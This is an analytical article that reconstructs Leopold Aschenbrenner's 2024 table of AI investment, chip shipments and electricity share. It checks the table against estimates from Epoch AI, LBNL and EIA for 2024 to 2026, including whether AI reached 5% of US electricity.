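# Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of AI chip shipments and AI's share of US electricity

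## What did the table forecast, and how was it calculated?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on AI's direction over the rest of the decade. One chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, contains a short table covering 2024 to 2030. It links annual world investment in AI to the AI chips that money buys, the electricity those chips need and their share of advanced chip production.

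Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do the job of a remote office worker, was plausible by 2027, and that superintelligence would follow by the end of the decade. He thought this would require an industrial mobilization to build chip factories and power plants. He then built a hedge fund based on this view. The fund grew to $45 billion, then shrank to about $10 billion when AI stocks fell in July 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*.

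Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), found the series useful but warned readers that it rested on "lots of speculation and projection". Aschenbrenner made no secret of this, and captioned the table a rough back-of-the-envelope calculation:

| Year | Annual AI investment | AI accelerator shipments (H100-equivalents) | Power as % of US electricity production | Chips as % of current leading-edge TSMC wafer production |
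|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ~$150 billion | ~5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| ~2026 | ~$500 billion | Tens of millions | 5% | ~25% |
| ~2028 | ~$2 trillion | ~100 million | 20% | ~100% |
| ~2030 | ~$8 trillion | Many hundreds of millions | 100% | 4 times current capacity |

An AI accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. The H100 was the most widely used accelerator in 2023 and 2024. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip can count as more than one. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, which makes Google's TPUv7 worth about 2.3. Aschenbrenner used a rougher conversion, counting Nvidia's B100 as two or more H100s.

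Shipments are the chips that manufacturers deliver in a year. The installed base is all the chips in service at a given time, including those delivered in earlier years. The table has a column for shipments but not for the installed base.

TSMC is a Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, which it cuts from silicon discs called wafers.

The table covers AI investment worldwide, and its power column compares the world's AI electricity use with US electricity production. In a footnote to the column's heading, Aschenbrenner wrote that not all of this power would be in the United States and that he used US production only "to give a reference class". The 5% for 2026 therefore means that AI worldwide would use an amount of power equal to 5% of US production, not that AI would take 5% of American electricity. If half the chips went abroad, the 20% for 2028 would mean that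 AI computing inside the United States used 10% of what the country generates.

### From dollars to chips

Aschenbrenner began with an estimate that the world would invest $100 billion to $200 billion in AI in 2024. Nvidia's data center revenue was heading for about $25 billion a quarter, or $100 billion a year. By the cost breakdown he cited, Nvidia's chips and networking gear make up between half and a little over 60% of the cost of a large cluster, so total spending on Nvidia-based clusters would be roughly $160 billion to $200 billion. His estimate based on the big cloud companies' accounts was a bit lower. He expected AI to raise the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta by $50 billion to $100 billion over the previous year, though other companies and some governments were buying too.

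From there he assumed investment would double every year. This is slower than the roughly threefold yearly growth he projected for the largest training clusters, and he reconciled the two rates by assuming that the biggest cluster would use a growing fraction of the world's chips. Doubling $150 billion twice gives $600 billion, but the table lists $500 billion for 2026. The difference is only rounding, since starting from $125 billion reproduces every later row exactly. As outside support, Aschenbrenner cited a forecast by Nvidia's rival AMD of a $400 billion market for AI accelerators by 2027. He took that to imply more than $700 billion of total AI spending, compared with about $1 trillion in his own forecast.

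Aschenbrenner estimated that Nvidia would ship about 5 million data center GPUs in 2024, a minority of them B100s. Adding Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, Meta's in-house chips and AMD's GPUs brought his total to 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents. He gave no separate growth rate for shipments in later years, which rise in step with investment.

### From chips to electricity

Gigawatts (GW) measure the rate of electricity use, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the total used over a period. A 1 GW load running all year uses 8.76 TWh.

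An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the equipment around it roughly doubles that. Aschenbrenner cited a figure of about 1,400 watts from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, where Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) had calculated it in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* from Nvidia's server design. A server with eight H100s draws about 10,200 watts in normal operation, or 1,275 watts per GPU. Storage, management servers and network switches bring this to 1,389 watts. They then assumed 80% utilization, meaning that the equipment averages 80% of that level over the year, and added 25% for cooling and other overheads. These two adjustments cancel, so the average draw from the grid is about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per H100.

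Aschenbrenner allowed for some gains in efficiency and settled on a round 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

He put US electricity production at about 4,250 TWh a year. This matches 2023 data from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. The EIA's *What is U.S. electricity generation by energy source?* lists 4,178 TWh from utility-scale plants and an estimated 74 TWh from small solar installations. Its *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* gives figures for 2025 that add up to about 4,520 TWh, an increase that would lower a 20% share to roughly 19%.

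Aschenbrenner did not show how he got from chips to percentages. This calculation is a reconstruction using 1 kW per chip and 4,250 TWh of US electricity a year, figures he gave in notes to the same chapter's table on the largest training clusters. The results fit his forecast closely enough to leave little doubt about the method. In the 2028 row, 100 million H100-equivalents at 1 kW each draw 100 GW. Over a full year they use 876 TWh, which is 20.6% of 4,250 TWh. The same steps give 1% to 2% for the 5 to 10 million chips of 2024.

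The table gives only "tens of millions" of chips for 2026, but a more specific number can be calculated from its electricity share for that year. Five percent of US electricity production is about 212 TWh a year, or an average load of 24 GW, which corresponds to about 24 million H100-equivalents.

The wafer column provides an independent check on the number of chips. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner assumed about 35 H100s per wafer and put TSMC's monthly capacity at 150,000 wafers on its 5-nanometer process, 100,000 on its 3-nanometer process, and perhaps another 150,000 on its older 7-nanometer process. Without the 7-nanometer lines, capacity is 3 million wafers a year, and the chips of 2024 take up 5% to 10% of it, as in the table. Including those lines would lower the range to 3% to 6%. At 35 chips per wafer, a quarter of the 3 million wafers yields about 26 million chips.

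| Year | Power share in the table | Energy at that share | Average load | Chips implied at 1 kW each | Chips implied by the wafer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1–2% | 43–85 TWh | 5–10 GW | 5–10 million | 5–10 million |
| 2026 | 5% | 212 TWh | 24 GW | 24 million | 26 million |
| 2028 | 20% | 850 TWh | 97 GW | 97 million | 105 million |
| 2030 | 100% | 4,250 TWh | 485 GW | 485 million | 420 million |

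*Reconstruction from Aschenbrenner's stated inputs.*

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The table's most consequential omission is the installed base, meaning the chips already running from earlier years. Its 20% for 2028 covers only the chips shipped that year. But AI hardware generally lasts several years, as Epoch AI notes, so most of the chips delivered between 2024 and 2027 would still be running. At the table's pace of 6.25 million chips in 2024 and a doubling every year, shipments from 2024 through 2028 add up to about 194 million H100-equivalents. At 1 kW each, they would draw 194 GW by the end of 2028, or roughly 40% of US production. If deliveries were spread evenly through 2028, consumption for the full year would be nearer 30%. The same calculation for 2026 gives 44 million chips and about 9% by December, compared with 5% in the table.

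The table also implies a constant price of about $20,000 per H100-equivalent in 2024, 2026 and 2028, calculated by dividing investment by shipments. But in his notes on the largest clusters, Aschenbrenner assumed that computing per dollar would improve by roughly 35% a year. If he had applied that rate to total investment, $2 trillion in 2028 would buy about 330 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has since estimated that chip performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), so his 35% was, if anything, cautious.

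The $20,000 is also hard to reconcile with his own cost estimate for the cluster that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. There he priced an H100 at about $25,000 and allowed as much again for networking, buildings, power and other costs, for a total of about $50,000. At that price, $150 billion buys 3 million H100-equivalents in 2024, fewer than he expected from Nvidia alone. The shipments column therefore starts too high for the forecast spending and then grows too slowly, and the two errors nearly cancel by 2028. If an H100-equivalent costs $50,000 in 2024 and computing power per dollar improves by 35% a year, $2 trillion buys about 130 million in 2028.

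The table keeps power per H100-equivalent at 1 kW throughout because Aschenbrenner thought gains in computing per watt would be limited once chips had moved to the lowest usable numerical precision. If a breakthrough came anyway, he expected companies to use the same power and get more computing from it. This seems sensible, since a company that has worked hard to secure a gigawatt is unlikely to leave part of it idle. But it means the 100 million chips and the 20% cannot both be firm forecasts, since a breakthrough would raise the first without changing the second.

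How far the table's shipments and power figures can diverge depends on how quickly chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the historical rate, which compounds to nearly a factor of four over four years. At that rate, either 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 would need only about 26 GW, around 5% of US production, or 100 GW would run some 380 million of them. On Aschenbrenner's reasoning, the second outcome is likely, so the power forecast should hold while the shipments forecast turns out far too low.

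Omitting older chips and rounding 1.4 kW down to 1 kW make the power column too low, while ignoring efficiency gains makes it too high. If we keep the table's shipments but count every chip since 2024, start at 1.4 kW and make each year's chips 40% more efficient than the last, the installed base draws about 101 GW at the end of 2028. That is 21% of US production, almost the same as Aschenbrenner's figure. The match seems to be more luck than design, because the same calculation gives 8% at the end of 2026, well above his 5%. It also assumes that cooling and networking improve as fast as the leading chips, which is probably optimistic.

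### The table on the largest training cluster

The chapter's other table is about a single installation, the largest cluster of chips that any one developer uses to train a model. Aschenbrenner had found that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, a little over threefold, and he extended that line from the GPT-4 cluster:

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparison |
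|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| ~2024 | ~100,000 | Billions | ~100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| ~2026 | ~1 million | Tens of billions | ~1 GW | The Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| ~2028 | ~10 million | Hundreds of billions | ~10 GW | A small or medium US state |
| ~2030 | ~100 million | Over $1 trillion | ~100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

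The chapter gives 20% of US electricity both as the load of all AI chips shipped worldwide in 2028 and as the load of a single cluster in about 2030. Aschenbrenner thought American natural gas could supply that cluster. The two percentages match because both are based on 100 million H100-equivalents drawing 1 kW each.

The world total includes the clusters. Based on the reconstructed loads, the largest cluster would use about 4% of the AI power added in 2026, 10% in 2028 and 20% in 2030, in line with Aschenbrenner's expectation that the biggest site would receive a growing share of the chips. Most of the rest would go to inference, which means running finished models for users. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview from the day the series came out, Aschenbrenner read through the cluster figures up to 100 GW and then added, "That's just the training cluster."

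The cluster forecast was accurate in its early years. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analyzes a dataset of 500 systems, the leader in March 2025 was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and a power requirement of 300 MW. Aschenbrenner's forecast implies about 320 MW for 2025. But the power needs of AI supercomputers in that dataset doubled each year, while his forecast had them more than tripling. Five more doublings from 300 MW would give between 9 and 10 GW in 2030, about a tenth of the power of the trillion-dollar cluster in the table's bottom row. He did not think AGI required a cluster that large, and guessed that one of about $100 billion, or less, would probably be enough.

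## How do actual spending and chip shipments compare with the table?

The world has spent a little more on AI than Aschenbrenner forecast, and by 2026 a dollar bought more computing power than his table implied. Shipments have therefore probably exceeded his 2026 forecast by a wider margin than spending has.

### Investment

Nobody publishes an exact total for AI investment, so estimates start either from the big cloud companies' accounts or from chip sales. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together reported roughly $250 billion of capital spending for 2024 and a little over $400 billion for 2025. Press reports put the largest companies' plans for 2026 above $700 billion. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that by March 2026 analysts had raised all their forecasts and roughly doubled the one for Google.

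Only part of this money goes to AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and all these companies buy offices, land and ordinary servers. The growth in spending gives a rough estimate of AI's share. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capital spending of the largest cloud companies had quadrupled by early 2026 from its level at GPT-4's release. If AI explains the whole increase, it accounts for three quarters of the total, or about $525 billion of a $700 billion budget.

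That figure leaves out everyone else who buys AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which leaves 29% for other buyers. But adding AI developers' bills to the cloud companies' spending would count some chips twice. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and much of that is rent on chips that a cloud company had already bought.

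Total investment can also be estimated from chip sales. At the average prices in Epoch AI's quarterly dataset, buyers paid about $108 billion for AI chips in 2024 and $135 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Since chips make up around half the cost of a cluster, doubling the 2024 figure gives a total of about $215 billion, well above the table's $150 billion and slightly above Aschenbrenner's range of $100 billion to $200 billion. If chip purchases in the last quarter of 2025 only matched those in the third, the same method gives about $370 billion for that year. The market research firm IDC put AI infrastructure investment in 2025 lower, at $318 billion, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

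According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar about 49% a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 implies that spending grows about 1.7-fold a year. Applying that rate to the two estimates for 2025 gives a projection of $530 billion to $625 billion for 2026.

| Year | Aschenbrenner's table | Estimated AI investment |
|---|---|---|
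| 2024 | ~$150 billion | ~$215 billion |
| 2025 | ~$275 billion (interpolated) | $318–370 billion |
| 2026 | ~$500 billion | $530–625 billion (projection) |

*Estimates calculated from Epoch AI's chip costs and IDC's total for 2025.*

The projection could be too low, since memory prices have risen sharply and chips may not have become cheaper at the usual rate. It is unlikely to be far too high, because the cloud companies planned to spend so much. The $500 billion forecast was therefore about right, or if anything slightly low.

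Keeping up the pace will be harder. In an analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page in June 2026, Isabel Juniewicz found that the combined capital spending of the five largest cloud companies was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to borrow or draw on savings. IDC expects AI infrastructure investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2029, while Aschenbrenner's doubling reaches that level in 2027.

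He also predicted that Nvidia's revenue in 2025 would exceed $200 billion, and it did by a small margin. Nvidia reported about $216 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Moving that period back a month to match the calendar year lowers the total to roughly $205 billion.

### How Epoch AI estimates shipments

Chip designers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the computing revenue that the company reports each quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using comments from Nvidia's earnings reports, and divides each part by an average price. It assumes that an H100 sold for $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. For the B200, the first main model in the next generation, Blackwell, it assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000.

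Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so using Huang's numbers would add around 0.9 million H100-equivalents. That is about 5% of all the computing power shipped by then, a small error for a method that relies on estimated prices.

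The estimates for other companies are less certain. Google doesn't disclose its TPU volumes, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which helps design and supply the chips, and divides that by a modeled price. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after taking account of Amazon's own disclosures, according to its *Changelog*. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the TPUs' total computing power by 36% after changing its assumptions about how quickly Google had moved to newer versions.

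In most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, and each is within a factor of roughly 1.5 of the central estimate. The dataset counts chips when they are delivered, so some counted chips were not yet running.

The conversion to H100 equivalents uses each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations. A B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, Google's older TPU v5e as 0.2, and the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export controls on China, as only 0.15. The conversion doesn't account for memory, so the B300 also counts as 2.5, even though it has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200.

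### Shipments by year

| Year | Chips shipped | H100-equivalents shipped | H100-equivalents per chip | Aschenbrenner's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.3 million | 1.3 million | 0.6 | Not covered |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 5.3 million | 0.6 | 5–10 million |
| 2025 | ~10 million | ~14 million | ~1.4 | ~12 million (interpolated) |
| 2026 | No estimate | ~33 million (projection) | No estimate | Tens of millions (24 million implied) |

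*Calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The 2023 row covers only Nvidia and Google.*

The 2024 total is near the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range. Even allowing for error in the estimates, shipments were probably not much above the middle.

For 2025, the quarterly dataset is complete only through September, by which time designers had shipped 9.7 million H100-equivalents. The full-year figure is based on Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which reports that new capacity in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024. This gives 14.3 million, or a little under 14 million after the cut to Amazon's chips, and leaves about 4.5 million for the fourth quarter. The full-year figure also fits the total stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a cumulative total of more than 15 million in January 2026, before fourth-quarter data were complete. With that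 quarter included, the total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million, triple that of a year earlier.

The figure of 33 million for 2026 is a projection from the 4.5 million shipped in the last quarter of 2025, using the growth rate of 2.5-fold a year that Epoch AI reported in October. At that rate, quarterly shipments rise from 5.7 million in the first quarter of 2026 to about 11 million in the last. The total is well above the 24 million implied by the table's electricity share. If the projection were too high by the full factor of 1.5, the corrected total would still be 22 million.

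Google's chips offer some support for the projection. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 0.8 million a year before, which is also 2.5-fold growth. TPUs made up about a fifth of all computing power shipped in the third quarter of 2025. If they kept that share, the whole industry shipped 9 to 10 million H100-equivalents in the same quarter of 2026, slightly more than the projection's 8.9 million. But Google was expanding its TPU program rapidly, and if its share grew, the industry total would be lower. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its fiscal third quarter, more than triple the year before, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

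A second check gives a lower figure for 2026, about 29 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Applied to the mid-2025 stock, that growth implies sales of about 11.4 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026, compared with 12.8 million in the projection. Scaling the full-year projection down by the same proportion gives the 29 million. Growth may also be slowing, though Epoch AI found the evidence for this statistically insignificant and noted that it could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in the quarter that ended in July.

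Around 30 million seems a fair guess for total shipments, which would be about a quarter above the forecast. Aschenbrenner's starting point was, if anything, slightly high, but computing power has grown faster than the yearly doubling he forecast.

The table's constant $20,000 per H100-equivalent was too low at first and is now slightly too high. Dividing estimated investment by shipments gives about $40,000 in 2024 and $16,000 to $19,000 in 2026.

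### Why counting chips misleads

Chip shipments can stay nearly flat while the computing power shipped grows quickly, and Google's TPUs are the clearest example. Broadcom shipped about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025 and roughly 800,000 a year later, but their computing power rose 2.5-fold. Across the industry, shipments rose only from 2.5 million to 2.7 million chips between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, but their computing power doubled from 1.9 million to 3.9 million H100-equivalents as Blackwell replaced the H100.

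Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), which estimates US data center electricity use for the Department of Energy, uses market data with just over 7 million accelerators shipped in 2024 and a forecast of 19 million for 2030. Those are physical chips, whereas Aschenbrenner's "many hundreds of millions" for 2030 are H100-equivalents. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). If that continues, the average chip in 2030 will count as about 15 H100s, and 19 million chips will equal nearly 300 million H100-equivalents.

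The number of chips and the number of H100-equivalents are easy to confuse because their totals are currently similar. Epoch AI estimates total shipments through late 2025 at roughly 20 million chips, which is also about the number of H100-equivalents. The totals match because the weaker chips of earlier years happen to offset the stronger ones of 2025.

H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure, because they don't capture memory and the connections between chips, which matter a lot for running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Aschenbrenner's forecast would look even more conservative by that measure.

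### Wafers, packaging and memory

The table put AI's share of TSMC's 2024 wafer capacity at 5% to 10% for 2024 and about 25% for 2026. The actual share in 2024 was around 11%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which covers the four largest US designers. Epoch AI estimates that these designers used about 400,000 wafers in 2025, or 12% of a world supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million. By that estimate, each wafer yielded about 35 H100-equivalents, as Aschenbrenner had assumed. At this ratio, the 33 million H100-equivalents projected for 2026 would need about 940,000 wafers, or 31% of the 3 million he used as his base. Newer designs that get more computing from each wafer would lower the share.

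Estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometer production imply a higher share. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of that production in 2026, and TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. These figures imply about 1.2 million wafers a year for AI, or 40% of Aschenbrenner's base, not counting the Blackwell chips that TSMC makes on an older process. However, the 60% includes the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers, which his column leaves out. His 25% forecast was probably a little low.

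In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected wafers to be less of a problem in the near term than advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. He was right about both through 2025. Epoch AI found that the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory became the bottleneck as packaging capacity grew. Over all of 2025, the designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of each.

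In 2026, wafers ran short. Demand for 3-nanometer chips surged as Nvidia, Google and Amazon moved to that process, and Chiam and colleagues judged that wafer supply had become the dominant limit while packaging was easing. TSMC could not respond quickly because it first had to build more cleanroom space. According to remarks quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, customers told TSMC's chief executive that they could get the power they needed and that its silicon was the bottleneck. Aschenbrenner had expected power to be the tightest constraint. But he had also warned that TSMC might not try hard enough to expand, and its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

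Analysts disagree about how far packaging has recovered. In a press report quoted by Parekh in *AI*, Handel Jones of International Business Strategies estimated that TSMC's output was still about 30% short of demand. Memory will probably stay scarce for longer, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Chip designers can get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but AI already uses nearly all high-bandwidth memory, so increasing the memory supply requires new production capacity.

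## Did AI reach 5% of US electricity in 2026?

AI computing in the United States probably used less than 5% of the country's electricity in 2026. US data centers as a whole passed 5% in 2025, but much of what they run is not AI. AI computing worldwide used electricity equal to 4% to 7% of US production, which is the comparison in Aschenbrenner's table.

| Measure | Electricity used in 2026 | Divided by | Result |
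|---|---|---|---|
| US data center share (all US data centers, AI or not) | ~300 TWh | US consumption, 4,306 TWh | ~7% |
| US AI share (AI computing in the US, with cooling and other overheads) | ~145 TWh | US consumption, 4,306 TWh | 3–4% |
| World AI load against US production | ~185–295 TWh | US production, ~4,390 TWh | 4–7% |

*Estimates calculated from LBNL, EIA and Epoch AI data, as explained below.*

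Both US totals are forecasts, because the year is not over. The consumption figure is EIA's November forecast, reported in *AI數據中心需求飆升 美國電力消費估2027年再創新高* (吳, 2026). The production figure comes from EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) and covers only the electric power sector. Including rooftop solar and factories' own power plants would raise production to about 4,640 TWh and lower the 4–7% share to roughly 4–6.5%.

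### All US data centers

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate data center electricity for LBNL by counting the equipment and working out how much power it draws. Their model has four steps:

1. Count the machines in service. The model takes the previous year's installed base, adds new shipments and subtracts machines that have reached the end of their service life, which is five years for servers with AI accelerators. In 2024 this gave 30.9 million servers, 4.2 million of them with accelerators.
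2. Estimate the average power of each type of machine. For a server, this depends on its rated maximum, its utilization and the power it draws when idle.
3. Multiply by the 8,760 hours in a year, and add up servers, storage and networking equipment.
4. Multiply by the facility's overhead for cooling and power losses. This ratio averages 1.45 across all US data centers and about 1.15 for those serving AI equipment, many of which use efficient liquid cooling.

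For AI servers, the second step uses this formula:

average power = (busy power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

Suppose a server draws its rated maximum of 10 kW when busy and 2 kW when idle. It averages 8.4 kW at 80% utilization and 3.6 kW at 20%. At 20% utilization, it uses about 32 megawatt-hours a year, or 36 with an AI facility's overhead.

The model estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity consumption. In its estimates, use grows by 22% to about 234 TWh in 2025 and by 29% to about 302 TWh in 2026. Dividing by EIA's consumption totals for those years gives data centers a share of 5.6% in 2025 and 7.0% in 2026. These figures exclude cryptocurrency mining. The shipment data end in the third quarter of 2025, so the 2026 figure is a projection.

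LBNL's previous report, from December 2024, estimated that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity consumption. The update implies about 168 TWh for the same year, mainly because newer market data show fewer GPU shipments and because LBNL now assumes that servers running trained models draw less power.

*Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower estimate, putting data centers at 4% to 5% of US electricity "today". Much of the gap is probably due to older data. EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, published the report in February 2026, and its range matches LBNL's 4.7% for 2024. Data centers' electricity use is growing so fast that relying on year-old data lowers the estimate by about a percentage point.

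The methods also differ. EPRI starts from the capacity of data centers in each state, so it must assume how much of that capacity they use to estimate their annual energy. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers typically use around 50% of their grid connection's capacity, but note that the evidence is thin. Scope doesn't seem to explain the gap, because EPRI's description of data center demand mentions cryptocurrency, which would raise its figure. If EPRI's range applies to 2025 and data centers' electricity use then grew by LBNL's 29%, their share of US electricity in 2026 would be 5.1% to 6.3%.

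### What EIA's data can confirm

EIA doesn't yet measure data centers' electricity use nationally. It collects data on how much electricity power plants generate and how much utilities sell to homes, businesses and industry, and publishes the data about two months later in its *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). The commercial sector includes data centers along with offices, shops and hospitals, so EIA has to infer data centers' effect from changes in commercial sales, or model it.

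In Virginia, it is fairly safe to attribute the growth in commercial electricity sales largely to data centers. Those sales rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025, more than in any other state except Texas, according to EIA data in CleanTechnica's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers* (2026). EIA also attributes the increase largely to data centers, with electric vehicles and the electrification of buildings contributing. OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026) explains that EIA's national figures for servers and their cooling come from a model.

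Better data may be coming. In March 2026, EIA launched voluntary pilot surveys of 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area (EIA 2026). It asked each company to report on at least one site. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the head of EIA described the pilots as a necessary step toward a mandatory national survey.

Commercial electricity sales provide a rough check on LBNL's model. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports EIA's estimates that commercial consumption grew 2.9% in 2025 and would grow 3.7% in 2026. EIA expects the sector to use 1,557 TWh in 2026, so those rates amount to increases of about 42 TWh and 56 TWh. LBNL's model puts the increases in data center use at 42 TWh and 68 TWh for the same years.

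The 2025 figures match only if the rest of the commercial sector did not grow. For 2026, LBNL's increase is larger than the whole sector's. Some of the difference could be electricity that data centers generate on site, which isn't counted in utilities' sales. Otherwise, the rest of the sector must have shrunk or LBNL's projection is somewhat high. If data centers accounted for exactly the 56 TWh increase, they would have used 290 TWh in total, or 6.7% of US consumption. If other businesses used 1% more electricity, the data center share would be nearer 6.4%. Either way, it was well above 5%.

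### AI computing in the United States

In the model, AI servers use only part of that total. Smith and colleagues expect them to account for 55% of data center electricity in 2030, not counting cooling. Their other figures imply a share of just under a quarter in 2024.

In 2024, cooling and power losses took 31% of data center electricity and networking took 4.5%, which leaves about 124 TWh for servers and storage. The model's 2030 figures imply that a conventional server averages about 0.26 kW. At that rate, the 26.7 million servers without accelerators used roughly 61 TWh in 2024. Storage probably took another 15 to 20 TWh, leaving about 45 TWh for AI servers. Adding their cooling and a share of the networking gives about 56 TWh, so AI used roughly 1.4% of US electricity that year.

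Modern Power Systems reported an earlier estimate, from research involving Epoch AI, that US AI power capacity was about 5 GW. Running at full load all year, that capacity would use about 44 TWh, a similar amount.

In LBNL's model, AI servers account for about 68% of the growth in data center electricity use to 2030. If they accounted for the same share of the 110 TWh added between 2024 and 2026, they would have used about 120 TWh in 2026. Including cooling and networking raises that to 145 TWh, or 3.4% of US electricity consumption.

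If AI's portion of data center use instead rises in a straight line from 2024 to 2030, AI uses about 127 TWh in 2026, or 2.9% of US electricity. If AI caused all of the growth in data center use, it uses 166 TWh, or 3.9%. AI's load also grows during the year, so it would be above its annual average by December. At the pace of the central estimate, it would be a little over 4% of average US consumption in December 2026.

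This range covers only the uncertainty in how to divide LBNL's total, which could itself be too high or too low. LBNL may have overestimated how many chips are in the United States. In its market data, the world's entire output of custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, goes to US data centers, even though Google rents out TPUs in Taiwan and the Netherlands. LBNL's US count for 2024, just over 7 million accelerators, is more than 80% of Epoch AI's worldwide estimate, although the two counts don't cover exactly the same chips.

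On the other hand, AI servers may be busier than LBNL assumes. Smith and colleagues ran a scenario with higher utilization for inference and higher idle power, which raised the average power draw of AI servers in 2030 by about 28%. The same increase in 2026 would put AI's share of US electricity at 4.3%. If AI also caused all of the recent growth, the share would be 4.9%.

A 5% share is possible, but only if several assumptions all favor a higher share. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, similarly puts AI at "only a few percent" of annual US power consumption, well below air conditioning at 12%.

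### AI computing worldwide

No agency measures global AI electricity use either. The best starting point is a January 2026 data insight listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page, which found that global AI power capacity had become comparable to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW.

Epoch AI multiplied the number of each type of chip sold since 2022 by the chip's maximum rated power. It then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover the rest of the servers, networking, cooling and power losses, which gave about 30 GW at the end of 2025. The 2.5 comes from a data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it fits the H100 too. Based on the SemiAnalysis server figures that Aschenbrenner relied on, each H100 accounts for about 1.7 kW at full load, including cooling, or about 2.5 times the chip's own 700 watts.

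This figure measures capacity, the power all the chips would need if they ran at full load at the same time. It is easy to misread as consumption. For example, Business Today (2026), covering a Stanford report, wrote that AI data centers "were using" about 29.6 GW by late 2025, of which 11.8 GW went to the chips. The ratio between those numbers is 2.5, the same as Epoch AI's. Actual use must have been lower, because some chips were idle and others had not yet been installed in a data center.

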